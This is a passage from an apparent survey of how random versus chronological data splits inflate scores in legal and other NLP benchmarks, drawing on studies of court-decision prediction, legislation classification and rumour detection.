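| 7,390 (all) | 0.20 | 1.09 | 1.67 |

The 0.20 for all labels under the random split comes from chance rather than drift, since both sets cover the same years. The test set has 5,000 laws with about five topics each, or roughly 25,000 assignments spread over thousands of topics, so many rare topics appear once or not at all. The chronological figure is eight times as large, partly because 371 topics never occur in the training laws.

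Both the divergence and the inflation grow with the number of labels and the distance in time, as the scores for 20, 100 and 7,390 topics showed. At the top level, however, label frequencies hardly change. The divergence there is 0.04, less than a quarter of the value in the three-topic example, yet the random split still inflated mRP by 5.3 points. Something besides label frequency must lower the score there.

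A large relative shift in label frequency between training and test data doesn't guarantee a large drop in score. Chalkidis and Søgaard measured this shift with the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, weighted by how far it moves. For the biomedical articles in BioASQ, with 16 topics, the distance between training and test labels is 29 times as large under the chronological split as under the random one, but micro-F1 is only 0.5 points lower. For the UK laws, with 18 topics, the distance is 8 times as large and micro-F1 is 8.9 points lower. The BioASQ ratio may exaggerate the shift, because a random split of 100,000 articles over 16 common topics may leave almost no distance between training and test labels.

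A more direct test is to hold the label frequencies constant and see whether the gap closes. *It's about Time* does this for two rumour collections by reporting both a plain chronological split and a stratified one. In the plain split of Twitter 15, rumours make up 55% of the training posts and 35% of the test posts. BERT's macro-F1 was 52.9 with the plain split, 52.8 with the stratified one and 87.9 with the random one, so the change in label frequency explains practically none of the 35-point gap. On PHEME, stratifying raised the score from 73.7 to 75.7, closing about a fifth of the gap to the random split's 84.8.

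Label frequency has a visible effect in hate speech detection. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) compares models trained on posts from the test period with models trained on earlier posts. Of the tasks in the study, hate speech detection had the largest gap and was the only one where the two training sets had clearly different label frequencies. When the researchers discarded posts from the test-period training set until its label frequencies matched those of the earlier set, the advantage of training on the test period shrank but did not disappear.

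### How far the wording moves

Measuring a change in wording means comparing how often each word occurs in two sets of texts. The KL divergence is awkward for this, since almost any new text contains words that are absent from the old ones. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the infinite values by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

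M is above zero wherever P or Q is, so no denominator is zero. For the three-topic example, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.042.

*ChronosLex* (Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair, 2024) examined UK laws, EU laws and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. It split each training set by date into an old half and a recent half, and compared the vocabulary of each half with that of the test set. In all three collections, the recent half's vocabulary was closer to the test set's.

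That alone doesn't prove that wording changed. If a collection contains more laws on fisheries in later years, its vocabulary shifts towards fish even if everybody writes about fisheries as before. So the researchers repeated the calculation within each label and averaged the results. With 127 topics for the EU laws, the divergence from the test set was 0.409 for the old half and 0.324 for the recent one. With 18 topics for the UK laws, it was 0.384 and 0.328, and for the human rights judgments, labelled by the articles the court found violated, it was 0.306 and 0.247. Vocabulary therefore also changes over time within a topic.

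Santosh and colleagues use this against earlier work by Chalkidis and Søgaard, which they read as attributing the drop in scores mainly to shifts in label frequency. The per-label result supports their narrow point that the input text drifts too. It doesn't show how many points of inflation the change in wording causes, because a classifier may ignore most of the words that change. As Santosh and colleagues note, the measure can also miss a real change when a word stays equally common but gains a new meaning.

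How well measures of data shift predict a loss in performance seems to depend on the task. *Time Matters* (2024), a study of biomedical language models, found a correlation between data shift and change in performance for hospital records and for recognizing biomedical names, but a weaker one for BioASQ. The biggest shifts and losses did not always occur between the periods furthest apart.

### When the rule changes

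Few experiments isolate a change in the correct label, because they require both versions of the rule. The benchmark by Akarajaradwong and colleagues has both versions of each section that a court cited, the text in force on the day of the decision and the text current in September 2026. They gave 13 open-weight models the facts, the question and the correct sections, once with each version of the sections, and graded the answers from 0 to 10 on the rubric that Thai bar examiners use.

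For the 487 questions whose cited law had not changed, the average scores differed by only 0.01. On the 759 questions with an amended section, reading the current text lowered the average score by 0.25 points. Scores fell by 0.45 points on the 428 questions where the amendment had changed the rule, and did not fall on the 331 where it had changed only the wording. The largest drop, 0.79 points, was on questions about repealed sections, because the current law has no provision for the model to cite.

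These models weren't trained on the benchmark, so their losses don't measure inflation, but they separate the effect of a new rule from that of new wording more clearly than the studies of splits can. The zero loss from new wording probably doesn't carry over to a classifier like BERT fine-tuned on old laws. A large model with the statute in its prompt can recognize that "each spouse" means the same as the older phrase, but a classifier that has learned to associate certain words with a topic may miss the topic when the words change.

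The law changes often enough to matter. Of 156,650 decisions by four Thai courts, 50.7% cite law that the legislature has since amended or repealed. The share is 67.1% for the Supreme Court, whose decisions in the sample go back to 1935, and 23.3% for a specialised appeal court whose decisions begin in 2016. These figures are upper limits on the share of answers that would change, since many amendments alter only the wording.

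A changed rule can also lower the score on a random split. If the training data includes cases from before and after an amendment, and the input contains neither the date nor the statute, the same facts can appear with two different answers, and the model can't get both right. If a chronological split falls at the amendment, the model trains only on the old answer and gets every later case of that kind wrong. The random split still gives a higher score, but the gap is smaller than it would be if the model could tell which rule applied.

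No one knows how much of the inflation in legal benchmarks comes from changed rules. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found that 10 give the full date of every item and 9 record which version of a statute the answer relies on. None of the 53 grades a model on the version.

### Texts that belong together

Drift explains only part of the higher score, because a random split can also put related texts in both sets. Near-duplicates are the most obvious case. *bioLeak* lists them separately from information leaking from the future, since a near-duplicate can make a test text easy without containing the answer. A model that has learned that one post is a rumour will probably give the same label to a copy with two words changed.

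*It's about Time* counts near-duplicates in the four rumour collections using the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. It counts a test post as similar if it is within a distance of 20 of a training post, which for English posts allows two or three different words. In Twitter 16, for example, two test posts about Steve Jobs's biological father had 13 similar posts in the training set.

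Similar posts made up 23% of the random test set for Twitter 15, about 30% for Twitter 16, 16% for PHEME and 14% for Weibo. They made up between 2% and 7% of the chronological test sets. BERT classified nearly all the similar posts correctly, including all 35 in the random test set for Twitter 15.

Subtracting the similar posts from the published totals suggests that near-duplicates don't explain much of the inflation, although these counts alone suggest they do. The third column of this table shows the resulting accuracy, which the study doesn't report.

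| Dataset | Random split, all test posts | Random split, similar posts removed | Chronological split, all test posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 137 of 149 (91.9%) | 102 of 114 (89.5%) | 85 of 148 (57.4%) |
| Twitter 16 | 78 of 83 (94.0%) | 53 of 57 (93.0%) | 48 of 82 (58.5%) |
| PHEME | 1,011 of 1,161 (87.1%) | 844 of 980 (86.1%) | 860 of 1,161 (74.1%) |
| Weibo | 868 of 933 (93.0%) | 743 of 804 (92.4%) | 834 of 933 (89.4%) |

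A random split inflates accuracy by 34.5 points on Twitter 15 and 13.0 points on PHEME. Near-duplicates account for 2.5 of those points on Twitter 15 and 1.0 on PHEME. Removing near-duplicates before publishing a random split is good practice, but in these collections it would leave the score almost as inflated.

The rest includes both drift and overlap that a character count misses, such as two posts about the same shooting in completely different words, and the subtraction can't separate them. The result also depends on the threshold. A difference of twenty characters is small in English but larger in Chinese, where a single character can be a whole word, and a stricter or looser threshold would move some posts from one group to the other.

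For PHEME, the test on held-out news events gives some evidence about what causes the rest of the gap. The held-out event can be older than events in the training set, so BERT may well have trained on later posts, yet it scored about as low as with the chronological split. Unfamiliarity with the story therefore seems to lower the score more than having only earlier training data, at least for breaking news.

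A recent study outside NLP takes this kind of overlap apart step by step. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, trained models to predict how soon developers would remove a line of code, using 120 software projects. The score is concordance, the share of pairs of lines that the model ranks in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gurov kept the model and the lines the same and changed only how he separated training lines from test lines:

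- With a split by file, concordance was 0.83.
- With a split by commit, so that lines added in the same change to the code stayed together, it was about 0.75.
- When the model trained on earlier lines and predicted later ones, it was 0.72.

The model used only facts known when a developer wrote the line. The file split gave a higher score because developers had added some lines together, and those lines tended to be removed together. The score fell by 0.11 from the file split to the forward test, and 0.08 of that drop appeared once those lines were kept on the same side of the split. Time alone could explain at most the remaining 0.03 in this test. It could explain more in other periods, because removal concordance ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 over five cutoff dates.

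Gurov first attributed the leak to shared deletions, where one large clean-up removes many lines. He tested this by keeping all lines from the same deletion on one side of the split, and concordance fell only to 0.77. Whether lines came from the same commit mattered more than whether they were deleted together. In legal data, the counterpart of a commit would be a contract whose clauses have the same drafter and template, or a lawsuit with many filings.

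Overlap of this kind also varies within one collection. Xue and colleagues used the same models and the same calendar to predict share prices from different types of company news. They scored each type separately with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which a constant guess scores zero. For headlines about clinical trials, the random-split score was 4.2 times the chronological one, and the score on a final set of later news was close to zero. They attribute this to similarities among headlines from the same period. For mergers and acquisitions, the random-split score was only 0.76 times the chronological one. Xue and colleagues suggest that the words that signal a takeover mean the same thing for share prices in every period.

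### The same test set with different training years

The most convincing evidence for drift comes from experiments that keep the test set the same and vary only the period of the training data. Differences in score then cannot come from one test set being harder than another. If all the training texts are older than the test texts, the differences also cannot come from training on texts written after the test texts.

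Søgaard and colleagues did this for headline generation, the task of writing a headline from the first sentence of a news article. They trained the same model three times on news from 1994 to 2003, first on a random half of the decade, then on 1994 to 1998, and then on 1999 to 2003. They tested each version on 20,000 articles from the second half of 2004. Each training set contained between 1.63 and 1.76 million articles, in similar proportions from the same news agencies and newspapers.

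The headlines were scored with ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences a headline shares with the one the newspaper printed. Copying the article's first sentence scores 0.110.

| Training data | ROUGE-2 on 2004 headlines |
|---|---|
| 1994–1998 | 0.161 |
| 1999–2003 | 0.208 |
| Random half of 1994–2003 | 0.205 |

Moving the training data back by five years lowered the score by 0.047, about half of the better model's gain over copying the sentence. Overlap with the test articles probably did not cause the drop, because every training article was at least six months older than the test set.

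Training on a random half of the decade's articles worked almost as well as training on the most recent five years, though only about half of the random sample was recent. Some recent text therefore seems to be enough. This also helps explain why a random split hides drift so well, since its training set always contains some texts from the same years as the test set.

A headline's spelling is part of the correct answer, so the move from "U.S." to "US" changed the correct output for the same article. Søgaard and colleagues say this contributed to the advantage of the newer training data, but they don't estimate by how much.

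They also studied a much shorter period, 62 days of tweets labelled by emoji. They trained a classifier on one day at a time and tested each version on tweets from 16 June. Performance correlated significantly with the gap in days, so drift can be measurable within weeks on social media.

For legal texts, Santosh and colleagues divided each training set into an older and a more recent half with equal numbers of documents. They trained a classifier on each half and tested both on the same later documents. All the classifiers used a version of BERT pretrained on legal text. For the laws, an extra component picked out the relevant words for each label. For the longer human rights judgments, BERT read each sentence separately and a small extra network combined the results. The table shows micro-F1 on the test set, and the last column shows the score after training on the whole training set.

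| Task | Old half | Recent half | Gain | Whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK laws, 18 topics | 78.26 | 79.34 | 1.08 | 80.61 |
| UK laws, 69 topics | 67.34 | 69.84 | 2.50 | 70.85 |
| EU laws, 21 topics | 72.19 | 76.20 | 4.01 | 78.57 |
| EU laws, 127 topics | 59.32 | 64.64 | 5.32 | 66.84 |
| Human rights cases, articles violated | 62.86 | 64.52 | 1.66 | 66.95 |
| Human rights cases, articles alleged | 70.54 | 74.96 | 4.42 | 75.27 |

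The recent half gave higher scores on all six tasks, including when the researchers measured macro-F1 or mRP. The 1.08-point gain on the UK laws is weak evidence on its own because scores varied by 2.5 to 3.6 points between runs, but gains on all six tasks are unlikely to be luck. The EU laws, where the wording of the recent half had moved closest to that of the test set, also had some of the largest gains. The match between wording and gains isn't perfect, since the gain for the articles alleged in human rights cases was 4.42 points with only a modest change in wording.

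These gains are smaller than the inflation for the same kinds of document, which was 7.5 to 9.2 points of micro-F1 on legislation. The models differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The recent half still ends before the test set begins, so it recovers only part of what a random split provides. Near-duplicates could also contribute to the gain, because a law that amends an earlier one often repeats its text, and such pairs are probably closer together in time. None of these studies counted near-duplicates in the legal collections.

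The reverse design keeps the training set and varies the test period. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, trained classifiers on six collections of news, fact-checks and customer reviews, then tested each one on texts from the training period and from two later periods. Scores fell with each later period for news topics and for two kinds of Amazon review, but not on every task. This design resembles real use, where a firm trains a model once and keeps it for years. It is weaker evidence of drift, because each period has its own test texts, and some may simply be harder.

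Training-set size can also distort the comparison. Some chronological tests train on the earliest block of data, predict the next, then add that block to the training data and repeat. The early models have less data than a model trained on a random split and may score lower for that reason alone. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) controls for this on 14 datasets with real dates by comparing each chronological version with a random one that has training sets of exactly the same sizes, so that only the order of the rows differs.

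With size held equal, models still scored higher on the random split, by an average of 0.023 in AUC. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The datasets cover subjects such as electricity prices and road safety, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to texts. The gap was largest for credit card fraud, at 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 transactions, but it was only 0.013 on the full 284,000.

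## How well do models predict court decisions that come after their training data?

Researchers have tested this most often on the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Its judgments are published online and set out the procedure so far, the facts, the legal reasoning and the outcome, in that order. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier to work out from a judgment's text, without the outcome, whether the state had violated a particular article. It was right in 79% of cases on average.

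Aletras and colleagues tested their classifier on judgments from the same years as its training judgments. The dataset had 584 judgments, 250 on Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment), 80 on Article 6 (fair trial) and 254 on Article 8 (private and family life). Half were violations, so random guessing would score about 50%. They used ten-fold cross-validation for each article, with equal numbers of violations and non-violations in each fold. They didn't split the judgments by date, so the classifier could learn from judgments newer than the ones it had to predict.

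### Past cases and random cases

In *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020) repeated the experiment with more cases, covering nine articles. They used the same kind of classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), which learns a weight for each word or phrase and adds the weights up. They removed the legal reasoning because it sometimes states the verdict. With random cross-validation, accuracy averaged 75% across the articles, from 61% for freedom of expression to 83% for freedom of assembly and for the right to an effective remedy.

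They then split the cases by date for the three articles with the most data. For each article, they trained one classifier on cases up to 2013 and tested it on cases from 2014–2015 and 2016–2017. They trained another only on cases up to 2005 and tested it on cases from 2016–2017. Because a date split leaves fewer training cases, they also reran the random-split version with the same number of cases as the set ending in 2013. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

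| Training and test cases | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, all cases | 80 | 80 | 72 | 77 |
| Random, reduced to the size of the set up to 2013 | 78 | 78 | 72 | 76 |
| Up to 2013, tested on 2014–2015 | 72 | 64 | 69 | 68 |
| Up to 2013, tested on 2016–2017 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 66 |
| Up to 2005, tested on 2016–2017 | 69 | 59 | 46 | 58 |

The fairest estimate of inflation comes from comparing the second row with the third and fourth, which gives 8 and 10 points. The 58% in the last row is harder to interpret, because ending the training data in 2005 also shrank it, from 356 to 112 cases for Article 3 and from 350 to 144 for Article 8. Accuracy hardly changed on Article 3 but fell to the level of guessing on Article 8. The researchers attribute this fall to changes in the issues Article 8 covers, such as correspondence, which looked very different 40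 years ago. But the Article 8 test set has only 56 cases, so the drop from 64% to 46% amounts to about ten cases.

*Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices in Machine Learning* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2023) examined Article 6, where the date split had lowered scores the most. The study used each year from 1979 to 2022 in turn as a test set. For each year, it trained one model on all earlier cases and another on the same number of cases drawn at random from the years before and after. Three of the four types of model scored higher with the random cases. The exception was Naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word frequencies. The gap was much smaller for test years from 2000 on. An ordinary random split might produce a wider gap, because it would also put cases from the test year into the training set.

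Steging and colleagues also varied how far back the training cases went, from 5 to 35 years, and performance changed little. If the court's reading of the right to a fair trial had changed a great deal, the oldest cases should have made predictions somewhat worse.

Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling also trained a classifier on only the surnames of the judges in each case. It was right 65% of the time, and they conclude that the choice of judges influences the decision to a large extent. The result doesn't establish that, because the surnames also indicate the country and rough date of a case. The judge from the accused state always sits on the panel, and judges now serve a single nine-year term. A random split also puts cases decided by the same panels in both the training and test sets. The researchers didn't try the surnames with a date split. With a ten-year gap between training and test cases,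 almost none of the judges in the test set would have appeared in training.

### Text written after the decision

Even with a date split, the input can leak the outcome, because judges already know the outcome when they write their account of the facts. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the court might word the facts to fit its ruling, but argued that the effect is probably small because the court mostly relies on facts that national courts have already established, it has to appear neutral, and the parties seldom dispute its summary. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, disagree. They argue that facts emerge during litigation as each side answers the other and witnesses change their stories, and that the court then keeps only the facts that matter under the rules it has decided to apply.

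In the 2016 study, the facts were the best single section for prediction, with an average accuracy of 76%, compared with 62% for the legal reasoning. Aletras and colleagues saw this as some support for legal realism, the view that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. But if judges choose which facts to include with the ruling in mind, the facts section would predict the outcome well whether or not legal realism is right.

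The court's procedure makes it possible to measure the leak. The court sends some applications to the government concerned, with a summary of the applicant's account and a list of questions, and publishes these "communicated cases", often years before the judgment. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court* (2021), Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues trained the same models on the same cases twice, once on the facts section of the final judgment and once on the communicated case. Both versions were trained on cases decided from 2000 up to a given year and predicted the outcomes of cases decided the next year.

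The models tested were an SVM and two BERT variants. H-BERT processes each fact separately and then combines them, and LEGAL-BERT was pretrained on legal text. The scores are macro-F1.

| Test year | SVM, judgment | SVM, communicated | H-BERT, judgment | H-BERT, communicated | LEGAL-BERT, judgment | LEGAL-BERT, communicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 75 | 64 | 82 | 66 | 82 | 58 |
| 2017 | 78 | 65 | 84 | 66 | 84 | 64 |
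| 2018 | 78 | 66 | 83 | 67 | 86 | 64 |
| 2019 | 79 | 65 | 92 | 64 | 90 | 60 |
| 2020 | 62 | 61 | 56 | 60 | 57 | 57 |

From 2016 to 2019, scores were 11 to 30 points higher when models were given the text of the judgment than when they weren't. The boundary dates were the same in both cases, so the date split can't explain the difference. For the SVM, the gap was 11 to 14 points, somewhat more than the 8 to 10 points of accuracy that an SVM lost when the 2020 study switched from a random split to a date split. The stronger models gained the most from the judgment text, and without it they did no better than the SVM.

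Hindsight may not explain the whole gap. A communicated case contains only the applicant's side, whereas the judgment also reflects the government's answer and the court's own investigation. Length does not explain the gap, since the SVM scored about the same when the judgment facts were cut to the length of the communicated case. The non-violation cases also included applications that the court had rejected on their merits. Those decisions are a different type of document from a judgment, and the models may have learned to tell the two types apart. A lawyer forecasting a ruling would have none of this information.

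Forecasting from the communicated cases was only a little more accurate than always guessing "violation". Violations made up 309 of the 519 test cases for 2018, 311 of 540 for 2019 and 342 of 509 for 2020, so that guess would have been right 60%, 58% and 67% of the time. The SVM was right 68%, 67% and 65% of the time. The models compare better on macro-F1, because a constant guess scores zero on the class it never predicts.

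Results from a single test year can be misleading. With the judgment text, H-BERT found 93% of violations in 2019 but only 38% in 2020. Medvedeva and colleagues compared the length of the 2020 cases, their vocabulary and the mix of countries with earlier years and found no explanation. Someone who tested only on 2020 would have concluded that the judgment text does not reveal the outcome. The comparison that Medvedeva and McBride quote, 92 against 64, comes from 2019, when the gap was widest.

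*JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a website of the same name that was already forecasting court decisions regularly. Every month, the site downloads the court's new documents, trains a new model on everything up to the previous month and predicts the latest decisions from the communicated cases. It had 4,929 communicated cases with known outcomes, and its training data also included the facts sections of other judgments from the past ten years. Medvedeva and McBride accept training on such a mixture because, in their view, only the test texts have to predate the decision.

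JURI SAYS was right 75% of the time over two years, compared with 65% to 68% in the 2021 study. Its larger training set and monthly updates may both have helped. But the paper doesn't report the share of violations among the decisions it predicted, so readers can't compare the 75% with the accuracy of always guessing the same outcome.

Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers on predicting court decisions and found only 12 that used information available before the decision, seven of them with text as input. Some papers report accuracies of 98% or 99%, but those that forecast from documents written before the decision score far lower. The review cites 67% for predictions from plaintiffs' claims, 61% for predictions from complaints, and an F1 of 57 for German tax appeals predicted from the lower court's decision.

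### The US Supreme Court since 1816

One of the twelve, *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017), is the best-known forecasting study of any court. Its model was a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, and it predicted 28,000 case outcomes and 240,000 votes by individual justices between 1816 and 2015. For each term, the model learned only from earlier terms. This is a rolling evaluation, in which researchers test repeatedly and move the boundary between training and test data forward each time.

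Katz and colleagues' model correctly predicted 70.2% of the outcomes and 71.9% of the votes. Over the past century, it did nearly 5% better than a baseline that ignored the details of each case. The researchers had tuned that baseline on the same decisions it was predicting, an advantage no real forecaster has. The model's lead is modest, but it was measured over a hundred years of cases, compared with four years for the two test periods in the 2020 European study.

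Katz and colleagues took their input from a database where legal experts record hundreds of facts about each case, not from the text of the opinions. They kept only facts that were in principle available before the ruling. This removes most of the hindsight found in a written judgment, but perhaps not all, because the experts fill in the database after the court has decided. The study didn't include a random split for comparison, so it doesn't show how much random splitting inflates scores.

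### Ukrainian decisions before and during the war

The largest recent test, *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026), uses 428,000 civil and commercial decisions from the public register of Ukraine, whose courts had to adapt to a war. It sorts the decisions into three periods: 2008 to 2013, 2014 to 2021, and 2022 to 2026. The second starts in the year Russia annexed Crimea, and the third in the year of its full-scale invasion. Within each period, the oldest 80% of decisions are for training, the next 10% for development and the newest 10% for testing.

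The models had to predict from the facts section whether the court had granted a claim, dismissed it or granted it in part. Ovcharov fine-tuned two sizes of XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R), a multilingual model related to BERT, and two versions with legal pretraining. Ovcharov trained each model on one period and tested it on all three. The table shows the macro-F1 of the two general models, averaged over three runs.

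| Model | Training period | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Base | 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| XLM-R Base | 2014–2021 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| XLM-R Base | 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |
| XLM-R Large | 2008–2013 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 41.0 |
| XLM-R Large | 2014–2021 | 73.2 | 66.4 | 51.4 |
| XLM-R Large | 2022–2026 | 68.6 | 64.3 | 59.1 |

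Ovcharov measures forward loss by comparing a model's score on the period it was trained on with its score on a later period. When trained on 2008–2013, the Base model falls from 67.2 on its own period to 46.9 on the newest one, and the Large model from 68.2 to 41.0. Part of these losses of 20.3 and 27.2 points may arise because the newest decisions are harder to classify. Comparing scores on the same test set removes that effect. On the decisions of 2022–2026, the Base model scored 13.4 points lower when trained on 2008–2013 than when trained on 2022–2026, and the Large model 18.1 points lower. About a third of the reported loss therefore comes from the test set rather than the age of the training data.

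Models with no training on the task also did worse on the newest decisions. An earlier paper, *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (Ovcharov, 2026), reports results for two large language models that classified 504 decisions from instructions alone. Nemotron Super 3's accuracy fell from 90.5% on the first period to 61.3% on the third, and Qwen3 235B's fell from 88.1% to 66.1%. Either model may have read some of the older rulings in pretraining. Unless that explains the drop, the newer decisions may be harder or their labels less reliable.

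Training on later decisions did not make the models worse at predicting earlier ones. On the decisions of 2008–2013, the Base model scored 2.1 points higher after training on 2022–2026 than after training on 2008–2013, and the Large model scored 0.4 points higher. Ovcharov reports improvements of 9.0 and 9.6 points, but those figures compare scores on different test sets.

### Does legal language only accumulate?

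Ovcharov's explanation is that legal language is additive. Legislatures pass new laws and seldom abolish old ones entirely, so recent decisions contain both old and new vocabulary. A model trained on recent decisions can handle older cases, but one trained on older cases has no training examples involving martial law.

The XLM-R scores fit this idea, but those of a simpler classifier fit it less well. In the earlier paper, Ovcharov trained a TF-IDF classifier, which counts words and gives extra weight to those that are rare in the collection. On decisions from 2008–2013, its accuracy was 86.5% after training on that period and 79.5% after training on 2022–2026, so training on newer decisions lowered its accuracy on old ones by 7.0 points. On decisions from 2022–2026, its accuracy was 69.3% after training on that period and 58.6% after training on 2008–2013, a loss of 10.7 points. The two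 losses are fairly close, but they look very different in the paper because it compares the 7.0 points with a forward loss of 27.9 points, which again includes the change of test set.

In the Thai benchmark, current statutes hurt models most on questions about repealed sections. A model that knows only recent Ukrainian decisions would have the same trouble with old rules that those decisions no longer reflect.

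Some of the forward loss may come from a change in the mix of outcomes. Dismissed claims make up about 22% of the decisions from 2008–2013 but a third of those in the later periods, where Ovcharov balanced the classes. The Base model's F1 also fell most on dismissals, by 21.8 points. Ovcharov attributes this to new grounds for dismissal under martial law, but a model that saw fewer dismissals in training would also tend to predict too few. The paper also cites charges of collaboration with the enemy as an example of new law, but these are criminal cases and so fall outside a collection of civil and commercial decisions.

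Ovcharov also trained models on the three periods one after another. In date order, XLM-R Base's score on the 2008–2013 decisions rose from 65.0 after the first stage to 71.2 after the last, which Ovcharov interprets as the model keeping its older knowledge. In reverse order, its score on the newest decisions fell by 14.3 points. But the model trained only on 2022–2026 already scored 69.3 on the oldest decisions, so the model trained in date order had little to forget. The model trained in date order also scored only 59.7 on the newest decisions, about the same as the 60.3 from training on that period alone. These results come from two runs in date order and one in reverse.

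A further experiment is meant to show that drift does not depend on the country. Pretraining XLM-R Base on Swiss judgments before training it on Ukrainian ones from 2008–2013 raised its scores on all three periods. Its score still dropped about as much between the first and last periods (21.3 points, compared with 20.3 without the Swiss judgments), but the drop between the first and second shrank from 12.0 to 6.4 points. The experiment did not test any model on Swiss cases split by date, so it can't show how fast Swiss law changes.

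### How far to trust the Ukrainian figures

The evidence the paper cites for treating 2014 and 2022 as turning points comes from its sole author's other papers. The drop in scores on later cases is probably real, since it appears in all four models, and in the two general ones it is several times larger than the variation between runs. It is less certain for the smaller legal model, which lost 11.2 points but whose score on its own period varied by about 8 points between runs. Smaller differences are less reliable. Two tables in the paper give different scores for models tested on their own period. For XLM-R Base, the scores are 64.4, 66.9 and 59.1 in one table and 67.2, 64.1 and 60.3 in the other.

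The labels are a bigger problem, because a program assigned them by searching each ruling for set phrases. In the earlier paper, Ovcharov used two language models to check a similar program on 300 decisions and estimated that about 9% of its outcome labels were wrong. One of the models disputed all ten labels of "partially granted", and Ovcharov dropped that class from the checked sample. The same class makes up more than a third of the decisions in the new dataset. Ovcharov acknowledges that the program may also make more mistakes on the newest decisions if courts began to phrase their rulings differently after 2022. Some of the apparent drift would then be errors in the labels.

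The TF-IDF classifier's scores of 86.5, 83.7 and 69.3 on its own periods also appear in the new paper, as a baseline far above every XLM-R model. Ovcharov explains that XLM-R breaks Ukrainian legal terms into three to five pieces and can read only 512 pieces, so it sees just the start of a document. That may be part of the reason, but the comparison isn't like for like:

- The TF-IDF scores are accuracies, although the new paper lists them as macro-F1.
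- They come from another collection, of 14,452 decisions, which includes criminal and administrative cases.
- Ovcharov sampled the training and test decisions within each period and kept the natural mix of outcomes, whereas the XLM-R models faced a date split and mostly balanced classes.

Ovcharov describes drawing 6,000 different decisions from each period, 5,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, but the collection has only 2,610 decisions from 2008–2013 and 4,842 from 2014–2021.

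The new paper also suggests that TF-IDF classifiers do well because they use the full text and can pick up explicit outcome phrases. The program that made the labels searched for the same kind of phrase. If the baseline's input included the ruling, its 86.5% measures how well it can find an outcome already stated in the text.

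## How are contracts and legislation divided by date in legal benchmarks?

Researchers usually split legislation by date, but the best-known contract datasets originally had random splits. In 2024, Salaün and colleagues wrote that legal NLP generally uses chronological splits, while Santosh and colleagues wrote that most work on legal classification ignores time. They disagree partly because they discuss different kinds of text. Salaün and colleagues cite datasets of EU laws and human rights judgments, and Santosh and colleagues' examples of random splits include the original versions of three contract datasets, LEDGAR, CUAD and UNFAIR-ToS.

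### The six datasets in LexGLUE

In 2021, Chalkidis and colleagues released LexGLUE, a collection of English legal datasets for comparing models across several legal tasks. Each dataset has a standard split. The table gives the years, with the approximate number of texts in brackets.

| Dataset | Task | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR | Articles violated, or allegedly violated, in human rights cases | 2001–2016 (9,000) | 2016–2017 (1,000) | 2017–2019 (1,000) |
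| SCOTUS | Issue area of US Supreme Court opinions | 1946–1982 (5,000) | 1982–1991 (1,400) | 1991–2016 (1,400) |
| EUR-LEX | Topics of EU laws | 1958–2010 (55,000) | 2010–2012 (5,000) | 2012–2016 (5,000) |
| LEDGAR | Type of contract clause | 2016–2017 (60,000) | 2018 (10,000) | 2019 (10,000) |
| UNFAIR-ToS | Unfair terms in the conditions of online services | 2006–2016 (5,500) | 2017 (2,300) | 2017 (1,600) |
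| CaseHOLD | Choice of the correct summary of a cited ruling from five options | No dates (45,000) | No dates (3,900) | No dates (3,900) |

In UNFAIR-ToS, the development and test sets both come from 2017. The development score therefore cannot show whether performance would drop further in later years, as it does between the development and test laws in MultiEURLEX.

LexGLUE splits five of its six datasets by date, not at random as Ovcharov states. The sixth, CaseHOLD, has no dates to split by. The mistake may come from the original random splits of LEDGAR and UNFAIR-ToS, which LexGLUE replaced. Ovcharov is right, however, that LexGLUE doesn't measure the effect of time. Because it has only one split per dataset, its scores include the effect of drift but don't show how large that effect is.

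The Swiss judgment benchmark is split by date, although Ovcharov says that researchers evaluated it on random splits. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer, 2021) criticizes random cross-validation in earlier work and calls a split by date more realistic. Its dataset has 85,268 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, and the task is to predict from the facts whether the court approved or dismissed the request. The development set covers 2015–2016 and the test set 2017–2020. *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (2024) gives 2000–2014 for the training set.

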